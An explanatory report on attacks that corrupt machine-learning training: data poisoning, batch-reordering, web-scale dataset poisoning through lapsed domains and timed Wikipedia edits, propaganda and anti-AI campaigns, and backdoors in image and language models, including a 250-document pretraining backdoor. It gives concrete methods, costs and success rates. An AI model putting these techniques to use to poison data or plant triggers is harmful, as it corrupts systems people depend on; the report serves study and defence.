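# Data poisoning and data reordering attacks on machine-learning training, and whether regulation can keep up with them

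## How a model is trained and where an attacker can interfere

Data poisoning and data ordering attacks sabotage a machine-learning model during training. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters some of the examples from which the model learns. In a data ordering attack, the attacker changes which examples reach the model, how they are grouped or in what order they arrive, without altering the examples themselves. Either method can make the model worse overall or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a signal the attacker has chosen.

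*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known case of poisoning to 2006, when researchers misled a system that learned to recognise computer worms. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) introduced ordering attacks fifteen years later. Legislators have begun to write duties against this kind of sabotage into law, most prominently in the EU's AI Act, but people disagree about whether the law can keep up. Much of that disagreement depends on who handles the data at each step and what each of them could change.

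A developer chooses a model's structure, which has a great many adjustable numbers called parameters, and an algorithm adjusts them until the model's outputs fit the examples. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) explains that developers therefore shape the model's logic only indirectly, through the dataset, labels, settings and updates from which training derives it, and that an attacker can work through the same things. An evasion attack, by contrast, leaves training alone and gives a finished model an input crafted to fool it, such as a doctored stop sign.

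### One photograph's route to the model

Suppose the example is an ordinary photograph of a stop sign on a small company's website. The website's owner controls it first, and may keep control for longer than the developer realises, because many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how a maintainer publishes the list and a client (here, the developer) downloads the images later, often with a third party's tool. If the company lets its domain name lapse before the download, anyone can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, which is about 40,000 images. Other datasets are periodic copies of a site, usually Wikipedia, where anyone who edits a page just before it is copied controls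 it for long enough to change the dataset. Neither attack needs help from the maintainers, curators or toolmakers, all of whom Carlini and colleagues assume to be honest.

The photograph also needs a label. In the image lists, the caption comes automatically from the web page's code and stays fixed in the list, so the new owner of a lapsed domain can replace the picture but not the caption. Elsewhere, people or other software supply the labels. In malware detection, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, an attacker can submit files to the platforms that collect suspicious programs, but antivirus signatures determine each file's label. An attacker may therefore control examples without controlling their labels. Clean-label poisoning attacks don't need control over labels, because every altered example still carries a label that looks correct.

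The training pipeline covers every step from collected and labelled data to the finished model: storage, loading, shuffling, batching and model updates.

A cloud host often stores the data. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI and partner agencies in four countries, tells whoever acquires data to guard it against insiders as well as intruders from the moment it comes in. It recommends cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from a file and that change if the file changes. This is sound advice for protecting the contents of files, but the hash of each photograph will still match if somebody later feeds the intact photographs to the model in an order they have chosen.

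Loading the data involves several pieces of software. The training program requests a file from the operating system, a disk or a storage network delivers it, and a prefetching routine reads ahead so that the processors do not sit idle. A library then shuffles the list of examples with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but depends only on a starting number, the random seed. The same seed and the same code therefore always give the same order. Finally, the library cuts the shuffled list into batches, the groups of examples used for each change to the parameters.

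Shumailov and colleagues say attack code could sit in nearly all of these components: the operating system, the disk, the sampling software, the storage manager and the prefetching. For large models, they write, the components may belong to "different principals", meaning that no single organisation is responsible for all of them. Vassilev and colleagues list control of source code as a separate attacker capability, and give as examples the random number generator and third-party libraries, which are often open source. A library author whom the developer has never met may therefore control how the stop sign gets shuffled.

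The attacker may also be a colleague. In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who it said had "maliciously interfered" with model training tasks, as Fortune (2024) reported. The company then sued the intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). According to TechNode (2024), the company alleges that the intern tampered with code in June and July 2024 out of discontent over the allocation of resources, and disrupted a research project but no official product. These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, but the access they describe is common, since people who work on a training run can usually edit the code that runs it.

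Developers often cannot inspect the whole training pipeline. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe pipelines spread over many separate infrastructures, often in the cloud, with large portions that the model's defenders can barely see.

### The update, and why the draw has to be fair

The photograph now reaches the model in a batch with, say, 31 others. The model produces an answer for each, and a loss function scores how wrong each answer is. The loss of batch $k$ is the average over its $B$ examples:

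$$\hat{L}_k(\theta)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{batch }k} L_i(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together and $L_i$ for the loss on example $i$. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, then makes one small change:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,\nabla\hat{L}_k(\theta_k)$$

The gradient $\nabla\hat{L}_k$ is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. The update moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss on this batch, and the learning rate $\eta$, a small number, sets the size of the step. Many versions also carry over part of the previous steps (momentum), so a batch can affect later updates as well as its own.

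An epoch is one full pass through the training data. With 50,000 images in batches of 32, an epoch takes about 1,560 updates. Shumailov and colleagues trained for 100 epochs in their main experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. That is about 156,000 updates, and the choice of batch matters at each one.

What the developer really wants is a model that does well on all the data, so the ideal step would follow the gradient of the loss over the whole dataset. Calculating that for every step would cost far too much. SGD uses the gradient of one batch as a cheap estimate, and the estimate is a fair one on a condition. Suppose there are $N$ batches. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of batch $i$ at the current parameters, and $p_i$ for the probability that batch $i$ is the one drawn. The expected gradient is then

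$$p_1g_1+p_2g_2+\dots+p_Ng_N$$

The gradient over the whole dataset is the average $(g_1+g_2+\dots+g_N)/N$. The expected gradient of a sampled batch matches this term by term only if every $p_i$ equals $1/N$. If some batches are more likely than others, the average step will, except by coincidence, point in a different direction from a step computed on the full dataset.

An attacker who controls how batches are drawn can change the gradient without altering any training example. Suppose a model has one parameter and four batches, whose gradients at the parameter's current value are 4, 2, −1 and −1. The full gradient is their mean, 1, and if each batch is equally likely to be drawn, the expected gradient is also 1. If an attacker rigs the draw so that the first batch comes up half the time and the others one time in six each, the expected gradient doubles to 2. If the attacker can choose the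 next batch outright and picks the third, the gradient is −1, and the parameter moves in the wrong direction.

This trick can still work even though real training programs usually shuffle once per epoch and use each batch exactly once. If the parameters stayed fixed during the epoch, the gradients would add up to the same total in any order. But the parameters change after every batch, so each gradient depends on the earlier ones, and the order has some effect on the result. A fair shuffle keeps that effect random. According to Shumailov and colleagues, developers rarely test or enforce the fairness of their shuffle.

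A non-random order also does not prove tampering, because researchers deliberately schedule examples to help training. Curriculum learning, for example, controls which data the model is trained on at each stage.

### Integrity and availability

Computer security has long classified attacks by what they damage, and the literature on training borrows two of its categories, integrity and availability. Roughly, an attack on integrity makes a system do the wrong thing, and an attack on availability stops people from getting proper use out of it. An attack that makes a model bad at everything could fit either category, because the model gives wrong answers and is of little use to anyone.

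Researchers disagree about whether an attack that lowers a model's accuracy violates integrity or availability. Shumailov and colleagues, in the founding paper on data ordering, class lost accuracy as an integrity failure and reserve availability for attacks that make training take longer or throw away its progress, though they acknowledge that other definitions exist. Vassilev and colleagues, in the NIST report that is the main US reference document, class indiscriminate loss of accuracy as an availability failure and reserve integrity for cases in which the predictions "align with the adversary's objective". *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, makes the same distinction as NIST. The same ruined image classifier is therefore an integrity failure under one definition and an availability failure under the other, so comparing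 results by label alone leads to mistakes.

In what follows, an integrity attack makes the model give particular wrong outputs that the attacker wants. An availability attack makes the model generally useless, or slower and costlier to train. Under this usage, the accuracy losses that Shumailov and colleagues report as integrity failures count as availability failures. NIST's distinction is more useful in practice because a general collapse in accuracy shows up in the routine measurements that every developer takes, while a model that errs only on the attacker's chosen inputs can score well on those measurements.

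### What the attacker can touch, and what the attacker can see

The buyer of a lapsed domain can modify training data hosted there, while an engineer with access to the training code can modify the training process. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) calls these two kinds of attacker dataset-level and training-level adversaries. It focuses on a customer who uploads a dataset to a cloud provider, agrees on a training procedure and gets a model back without knowing whether the provider followed the procedure.

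Defences that work against the first attacker tend to fail against the second. Cleaning the dataset achieves little if the customer cannot tell whether the provider trained on it. Training algorithms with a mathematical guarantee against poisoning do not help if the provider runs a different one. The customer can still inspect the finished model, but inspection methods rely on assumptions about what a backdoor looks like. Jia and colleagues evaded Neural Cleanse, a widely studied inspection method, by having the malicious server lower the learning rate while it trained on the backdoored data.

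The customer can still measure the model's accuracy on data held back from the provider. Cinà and colleagues conclude that a malicious provider has no use for an attack that only ruins accuracy, because the customer would reject the model. A backdoor that leaves accuracy high would suit the provider better, as would an attack that slows the model's answers without making them wrong.

Data ordering belongs to the training level. An outsider can arrange a dataset in any order, but an honest shuffle removes that order. To control the order used in training, an attacker has to interfere with the shuffle or a later step. In the NIST vocabulary, reordering fits the wide category of poisoning, which covers any attack during training, and the capability of source code control. It does not fit the narrower category of data poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues define as inserting or modifying training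 samples.

An attacker's knowledge is separate from their access. A white-box attacker can see inside the target model, including its parameters, and calculate its loss directly. A black-box attacker can do neither, so they often train a surrogate model and use its responses to estimate the target's. Many papers add grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the model's structure but not its parameters.

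A black-box attacker can still be powerful in an ordering attack. The one described by Shumailov and colleagues knows nothing about the model and has not seen the data before training starts, but sits inside the training pipeline, sees every batch and decides what the model trains on next. The researchers call this one of the strongest threat models in the literature. The attacker's surrogate model can be crude. In the CIFAR-10 experiments it was LeNet-5, an old, small network that could not learn the images nearly as well as the ResNet-18 under attack, but its losses still tracked the target's closely enough for the attacker to choose a damaging order.

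## Data poisoning: adding or altering training examples

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to harm or steer the model. Unlike an attacker who reorders batches, a poisoner can do this from outside the training pipeline.

The definition includes a purpose because training data is often bad without anyone tampering with it. Web pages contain mistakes, and many captions have little to do with their pictures. Carlini and colleagues note that large neural networks tolerate a lot of random error, and that noisy data can even help a model handle unfamiliar inputs. Random errors largely cancel out because they push the model in many directions, while a poisoner's errors all push it the same way. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) also distinguishes naturally bad data from purposely poisoned data, and gives Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an early example of poisoning.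 Microsoft shut Tay down in 2016 after 16 hours online, because internet trolls had got it to post offensive tweets.

Not all researchers define poisoning this way. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) found that some reserve the term for changes to the training data, while others include changes to the training procedure, which the review calls model poisoning. The review also counts deleting examples as poisoning, and notes that hardly anyone has studied deletion. This report groups leaving out whole examples with data ordering attacks, since the remaining examples are intact.

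### The attacker's problem

A poisoner does not set the model's parameters. The poisoner picks some of the data, the developer trains on all of it, and only the finished model shows whether the attack worked. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, write this as an optimisation problem with two levels. Suppose the attacker wants the model $F$ to give one particular photograph $x^t$, the target, the wrong label $y^{\text{adv}}$. The dataset has $N$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and the attacker may add a small change $\Delta_i$ to a few of the images. The attacker then has to solve

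$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal{C}}\; L\big(F(x^t,\theta(\Delta)),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training, in which the developer looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on the data, including the poisoned images. In the left-hand part, the attacker looks for permitted changes, from the set $\mathcal{C}$, that give the trained model a low loss on the wrong answer. An attacker who wanted general damage would instead try to raise the loss on ordinary test images.

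This is easier to see in a model with a single parameter, the average of the data, which is the number with the smallest total squared error. If 1,000 clean values average 0 and an attacker adds ten values of 100, the average moves to 1,000/1,010, or about 0.99. Adding a single value of 1,000 would move it at least as far, so when there is no limit on the values, the number of poisoned examples hardly matters.

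Now suppose the developer first clips every value to the range −3 to 3, which leaves the clean values unchanged. The ten poisoned values shrink to 3 each, and the average moves by only 30/1,010, or about 0.03. To get back to 0.99, the attacker would need 493 poisoned values, a third of the enlarged dataset. Clipping limits how much each example can move the average, so a crude attacker has to control a large proportion of the data. Real models can be more fragile than an average, but crude attacks on them still need a sizeable share. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2017 finding that an attacker who could modify 3% of a training set cut test accuracy by 11%, even against strong defences. In a dataset of 400 million images, the attacker would have to modify 12 million to reach 3%.

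Clipping leaves a poisoned value of 2.9 unchanged, though. A neural network also has so many parameters that an attacker can change its answer for one picture and almost nothing else, and this kind of attack needs far less data.

### Flipped labels, clean labels and matched gradients

In label flipping, the attacker changes a picture's label but not the picture itself. To make a model classify a particular photo of an otter as a dog, the attacker adds that photo to the training set with the label "dog". Shafahi and colleagues point out that one such example can be enough, because a network that fits its training data closely will repeat the label when it is given the picture again. But anyone who looks at the example can see the mistake, and Geiping and colleagues say that existing checks catch flipped labels easily. Many attackers also have no control over the labels.

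*Poison Frogs* got around this with clean-label poisoning. The attacker starts from a base image $b$, say a dog, and a target $t$, say a fish that the model should mistake for a dog. Write $f(x)$ for the features of an image, meaning the numbers that the network has computed just before its final layer picks a label. The poison image $p$ is the solution of

$$p=\arg\min_{x}\;\|f(x)-f(t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

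The first term pulls the image's features towards those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to the dog's, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. A human labeller correctly labels the image "dog", but the network's final layer receives almost the same features as it would for the fish. Training the network to classify the poison as a dog shifts the boundary between the two classes, so the fish ends up on the dog side.

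Shafahi and colleagues tried this on a pre-trained network, retraining only its final layer. One poison image in a training set of 1,801 was enough in all 1,099 trials, and accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2%. They explain that this was a favourable case because the final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and could fit all 1,801 images. When they retrained all the layers, the network learned to tell the poison from the target, and they needed about 50 poison images, each with a faint overlay of the target, to succeed up to 60% of the time. In a later, harsher test, Geiping and colleagues used the same feature-matching idea against a ResNet-18, a common image network, trained from scratch. It worked in 1.25% of attempts.

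The alternative is to solve the two-level problem directly, but for a deep network that would mean tracing the effect of every pixel through the entire training run. *MetaPoison* (2020) approximated the solution by tracing those effects through only a few training steps at a time, and produced the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks trained from scratch. Even so, Geiping and colleagues calculated that using this method to poison ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs, would take over 500 days on one graphics processor.

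Their own method, gradient matching, took less than four hours. If the attacker could slip in the mislabelled otter, its gradient would enter the updates and pull the parameters towards the wrong answer. The attacker can't do that, but can alter $P$ permitted images until their average gradient resembles the one the otter would have produced:

$$\nabla_\theta L\big(F(x^t,\theta),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

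The developer's own SGD steps then lower the attacker's loss as a side effect. In practice the attacker matches only the direction of the gradient, and only at the parameters of one clean, fully trained model. The match is not guaranteed to hold throughout another developer's training run, but it often held well enough for the attack to work. When 0.05% of ImageNet was altered, with no pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch misclassified the target 80% of the time.

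The attack works much better when the attacker correctly guesses the network's design. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, attacks prepared on a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against that design and 8% of the time against VGG11, an older one. Preparing the poisoned images on several designs at once closed much of the gap.

Defences did poorly. The network represented poisoned and clean images so similarly that filters told them apart little better than chance. Differentially private training, which limits how far any one example can move the parameters and adds random noise, pushed the attack's success rate below 15%, but getting it that low reduced accuracy on clean images by more than 20%.

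### Getting the examples into the dataset

In all of these experiments, the attacker already controls part of the training data. Carlini and colleagues investigated whether an outsider could gain that control. On the day the image dataset COYO-700M was released in August 2022, they found that the lapsed domains hosting 0.1% of its images could already be bought for less than $1,000. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, which gave domains time to lapse before the release. They also bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets, served no images from them and logged the requests. They recorded more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

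They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Because the captions are fixed, they looked for purchasable images whose captions already named the label they wanted, and swapped the pictures. Like label flipping, this pairs images with the wrong labels, but it changes the image instead of the label. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time.

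Attacking Wikipedia's periodic copies takes good timing rather than money, because editors undo most vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia makes the copies on a published schedule and works through the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when an article would be copied, to within about half an hour in most cases. They estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into the copies of 6.5% of English articles, and a median of 8.2% in the other languages they examined. They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that blocks and limits on editing would lower these figures.

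The researchers found no evidence that anybody had bought domains to poison either of the two datasets they checked. The maintainers of six datasets have since published cryptographic hashes of the images, but rejecting images that don't match can remove much of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who rejected every mismatch would throw out 1.8 million images, nearly all of them presumably harmless, since websites routinely resize and re-encode pictures.

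Language models learn largely from copies of ordinary web pages, and strangers can comment on many of them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set through Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. About 71.9% of comments survive conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting pages pass the quality filters, so an attempt on a random page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training set. At that rate, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to land 250 documents, the number that a 2025 study found sufficient to plant a backdoor. Targeting only pages with comments would reduce this to about 6,300 attempts. Spam filters and logins would raise both numbers, but the size of the increase is unknown because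 Graf and colleagues, for ethical reasons, posted nothing on live sites.

They also trained models on planted text that praised one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When the planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, their largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of test pairs, against 52.5% for a clean model. Further training on clean examples of instructions and chat cut that 19-point gap to under 3 points, though a gap of more than 7 points remained in the smallest model. The largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to commercial models.

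### Campaigns against real crawlers

By 2026 people were openly trying to poison commercial models. Poison Fountain began in January, according to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). Its stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and its members reportedly work for major US AI companies. Participating website owners forward requests from crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, to a service that generates a new page of faulty code or text each time.

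For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked 322 poisoned pages by hand. They found a real defect, such as broken logic or an invented fact, in 68% of them, and could identify none in the others. The usual filters would not stop the defective pages. When the researchers ran the poisoned code through a public pipeline for cleaning training data, 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of genuine code, because the pipeline checks format and not whether the code is right.

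Very little of it had reached the archive, however. From January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain, and each monthly crawl holds roughly 2 billion items. It stored another 550 from two crawler tarpits, which are endless mazes of generated pages that waste a crawler's time. One tarpit page from 2025 was included in FineWeb, a published training dataset. Every captured page came from a site run by the developer of the tool involved, which does not suggest wide adoption. AI companies also run their own crawlers and don't publish what they collect, so the full intake could be larger. These counts don't measure whether any model got worse.

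According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which documents the training of a multilingual language model, a group of pro-Kremlin websites called the Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood training data more than to reach human readers. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found 37 of the network's English articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

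It is unknown whether any model has learned from the Pravda articles. DFRLab tested this by giving a model the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it produced the rest word for word. The test requires a large public model that has had no chat training. DFRLab used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before most of the articles existed.

DFRLab's tests with older propaganda gave mixed results. Llama reproduced almost verbatim a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biolabs in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. DFRLab could not get the model to output anything from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Many pages from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, were blank in the archive because Common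 Crawl's crawler does not run the scripts that load their text. DFRLab still concludes that the Pravda articles "will almost certainly skew" future models, but its Doppelgänger result is a reason to be less sure.

Much of the other evidence that people cite concerns web search. *TildeOpen LLM* cites an audit in which ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of responses, but chatbots often look things up while answering, and a bad search result would produce the same answer as bad training data. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post on the blog Schneier on Security, describes how a journalist invented a hot-dog-eating championship on a personal website and found leading chatbots repeating it within 24 hours. That is far too fast for training, so the chatbots must have found the page by searching. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes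 a false report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. It appeared in a DuckDuckGo search summary, so it probably came from search too.

A company can block a website from its search results immediately, but DFRLab holds that only complete retraining removes poison from a model's parameters. That may be too pessimistic, since Vasilios Mavroudis, who worked on the 250-document study, told Fortune (2025) of preliminary evidence that continued training on clean data weakens the effect. Graf and colleagues saw a similar weakening in their larger models. Keeping the material out of the training data is simpler. The TildeOpen team removed the Pravda sites and other domains under EU sanctions before training, and believes it was the first to filter out Russian state propaganda in this way.

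Developers also have to expect several poisoning campaigns at once, because a single web crawl can collect data from all of them. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, planted seven different backdoors in one image model with a slight loss of accuracy. Existing defences, which researchers had tested against one attack at a time, left the attacks working 64% of the time on average. A new defence that measures how quickly the model learns each example cut this to 8%, though it discards 40% of the training data.

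### Artists, mazes and propaganda

Under this definition, some artists poison data too. Nightshade is a free tool that makes small changes to a picture so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues report 250,000 downloads in its first five days, and cite a finding that fewer than 100 treated pictures can corrupt how the generator Stable Diffusion XL responds to a prompt. An artist who uses Nightshade alters likely training examples in order to harm the model, but doesn't break into any system and harms only developers who train on the pictures, often without asking. The term "data poisoning" describes the technique, not whether a particular use of it is wrong. Glaze, a related tool that disguises an artist's style to prevent imitation, also fits the definition because it works by steering what the model learns. A visible signature on a painting doesn't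 fit the definition, even if a model learns to copy it.

Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for many websites, leads unwanted crawlers into a maze of AI-generated pages that look real but have nothing to do with the site. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Poisoning* classifies this as poisoning, but Cloudflare says its aim is to waste the crawler's computing resources. Under the definition used here, such a maze is data poisoning only if the operator also hopes to damage the model; it is not enough that some of the pages end up in a training set.

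Propaganda counts as data poisoning if it was written so that crawlers would feed it to a model. If it was written for human readers, it is ordinary bad data, even if a model memorises it, as Llama did with RT's articles. The text can be identical in both cases, so a developer would need evidence about the publisher. DFRLab points out that the Pravda site's settings and list of pages make it easy to archive, but the same is true of any site set up to attract visitors from search engines. Publishing millions of articles that few people read is better evidence of intent, but a developer can't see that from the articles themselves.

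## Backdoors: hidden behaviour set off by a trigger

A backdoored model behaves like an untampered model on ordinary inputs, but produces the behaviour the attacker wants when an input contains the trigger, a signal the attacker chose. For example, a road-sign classifier might label ordinary signs correctly but label a stop sign "speed limit" when it has a yellow sticker on it.

Researchers usually report one number for each condition. Fendley and colleagues call these clean performance, which should stay close to that of an untampered model, and attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. Almost anything a model can detect can serve as a trigger. In an image, it may be a sticker or a single pixel. In text, it is often a fixed string that rarely occurs otherwise, but Fendley and colleagues also describe attacks triggered by a property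 of the whole passage, such as its sentence structure.

Ordinary accuracy tests miss backdoors because the held-back examples don't contain the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't add it to the test, and guessing it is impractical because there are about 140 trillion strings of ten lowercase letters alone. Detection methods therefore look for other traces of tampering.

Shafahi and colleagues' attack, in which a poisoned network classified a fish as a dog, isn't a backdoor. The attacker picks one photograph in advance, and the model misclassifies it without any change to the image. A backdoor requires someone to add a trigger, but it works on any input to which the attacker can add one. The planted preference for Citroën over Renault isn't a backdoor either, because it has no trigger and affects everyone who asks.

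Evasion attacks exploit faults that nobody planted, which *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes as bugs in non-malicious models. An attacker who exploits a bug has to find a pattern that happens to work, while one who plants a backdoor can pick the pattern freely. Trying the same input on a clean model helps to tell the two apart. When Gu and colleagues put a yellow square on their test signs, accuracy fell from 90% to 82% for a clean network and from 86.4% to 1.3% for a backdoored one.

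### The BadNets procedure

The attacker in *BadNets* is a training provider who has to return a network with the structure the customer specified and a good test score. If the attacker could add parts, a backdoor would be easy to build. A second network could detect the trigger, and a final layer could override the answer whenever the trigger appeared. Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether training could make the customer's specified network do its normal task and also respond to the trigger, with no added parts.

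They began with images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They copied a random selection of the training images, added the pixel to the copies and gave the copies a wrong label, so that a 7 with the pixel might be labelled 8. The original 7 stayed in the dataset with its correct label. Then they trained the network on the original and altered images together, sometimes adjusting the step size or batch size to get the training to converge.

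The researchers tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. On images with the pixel, the network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. A harder version of the attack, in which the pixel had to turn every digit into the next one up, worked on more than 99% of images. It succeeded even when the altered copies made up only 10% of the training set, though that is a very large share by later standards.

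They then moved on to 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs, with a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a Post-it note. All three networks classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for the honest network. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note off afterwards.)

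All of these attacks used altered pictures with wrong labels, though researchers have since planted backdoors using only unaltered examples.

### Why a network learns the shortcut

The training set now contains the same 7 twice. The original is labelled 7, and the copy with the pixel is labelled 8. The two images differ only in that pixel, so the network must use it to match both labels. The pixel is also easy to learn because it looks the same every time.

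A simplified model shows why this does so little harm to the rest of the network. Suppose the score $s$ for the attacker's label is the ordinary evidence from the image, $c(x)$, plus a weight $w$ that counts only when the trigger is there:

$$s=c(x)+w\,t,\qquad t=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the trigger is present}\\0&\text{if it is absent}\end{cases}$$

The slope of the loss with respect to that weight is

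$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\,t$$

For a clean example $t=0$, so the slope is zero and SGD does not change $w$. Each poisoned example pushes $w$ up, and no number of clean examples will push it back down. The weight never changes an answer on a clean image, so the model still passes the accuracy test.

In real networks, the same parameters serve many purposes, rather than one weight being reserved for the trigger, so clean training can disturb a backdoor. Even so, Gu and colleagues found that some first-layer filters in the digit networks appeared to do nothing except detect the trigger. In a traffic-sign network, they found three groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the trigger was present.

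These neurons partly survived retraining, though the attack became much weaker. Gu and colleagues adapted a backdoored network from US to Swedish traffic signs by retraining its last layers on clean pictures, as a customer who had downloaded it might do. Adding the trigger then cut its accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. The trigger cut the accuracy of a network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, by only 2.5 points.

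### From a share of the data to a number of documents

Developers first pretrain language models on enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Post-training then turns the model into a usable assistant. How much of the pretraining text would an attacker need to control to plant a backdoor?

Researchers used to express the amount of poison a backdoor needs as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of five sizes on 100 billion tokens each and poisoned 0.1% of the text in most of their tests. Their simplest backdoor, which made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, still worked at 0.001%. If an attack's success depends on the percentage poisoned, large models have some protection, because developers train them on more text and the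 attacker has to supply more poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* and found it wrong. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

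The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. A poisoned document began with a stretch of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then by random tokens. To measure success, the researchers gave the finished model 300 ordinary prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what came out. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the successive tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_T$, then

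$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p_i\Big)$$

A text in which every token has a probability of 1 in 50 has a perplexity of 50. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text is noticeably worse.

With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The researchers tested no number in between, so the threshold for this backdoor could be anywhere from just over 100 to 250. The backdoor also started working at about the same stage of training in large and small models, especially with 500 documents.

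The table shows the attacker's resulting share of the data. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. The last column gives the number of documents the attacker would have needed if success required poisoning a fixed 0.001% of the data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.001% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 70 |
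| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 240 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 830 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 1,550 |

The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model on its standard dataset, and the extra text made no visible difference. The simplified model above would give the same result, since clean examples don't change the trigger's weight. Souly and colleagues suggest another explanation, that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

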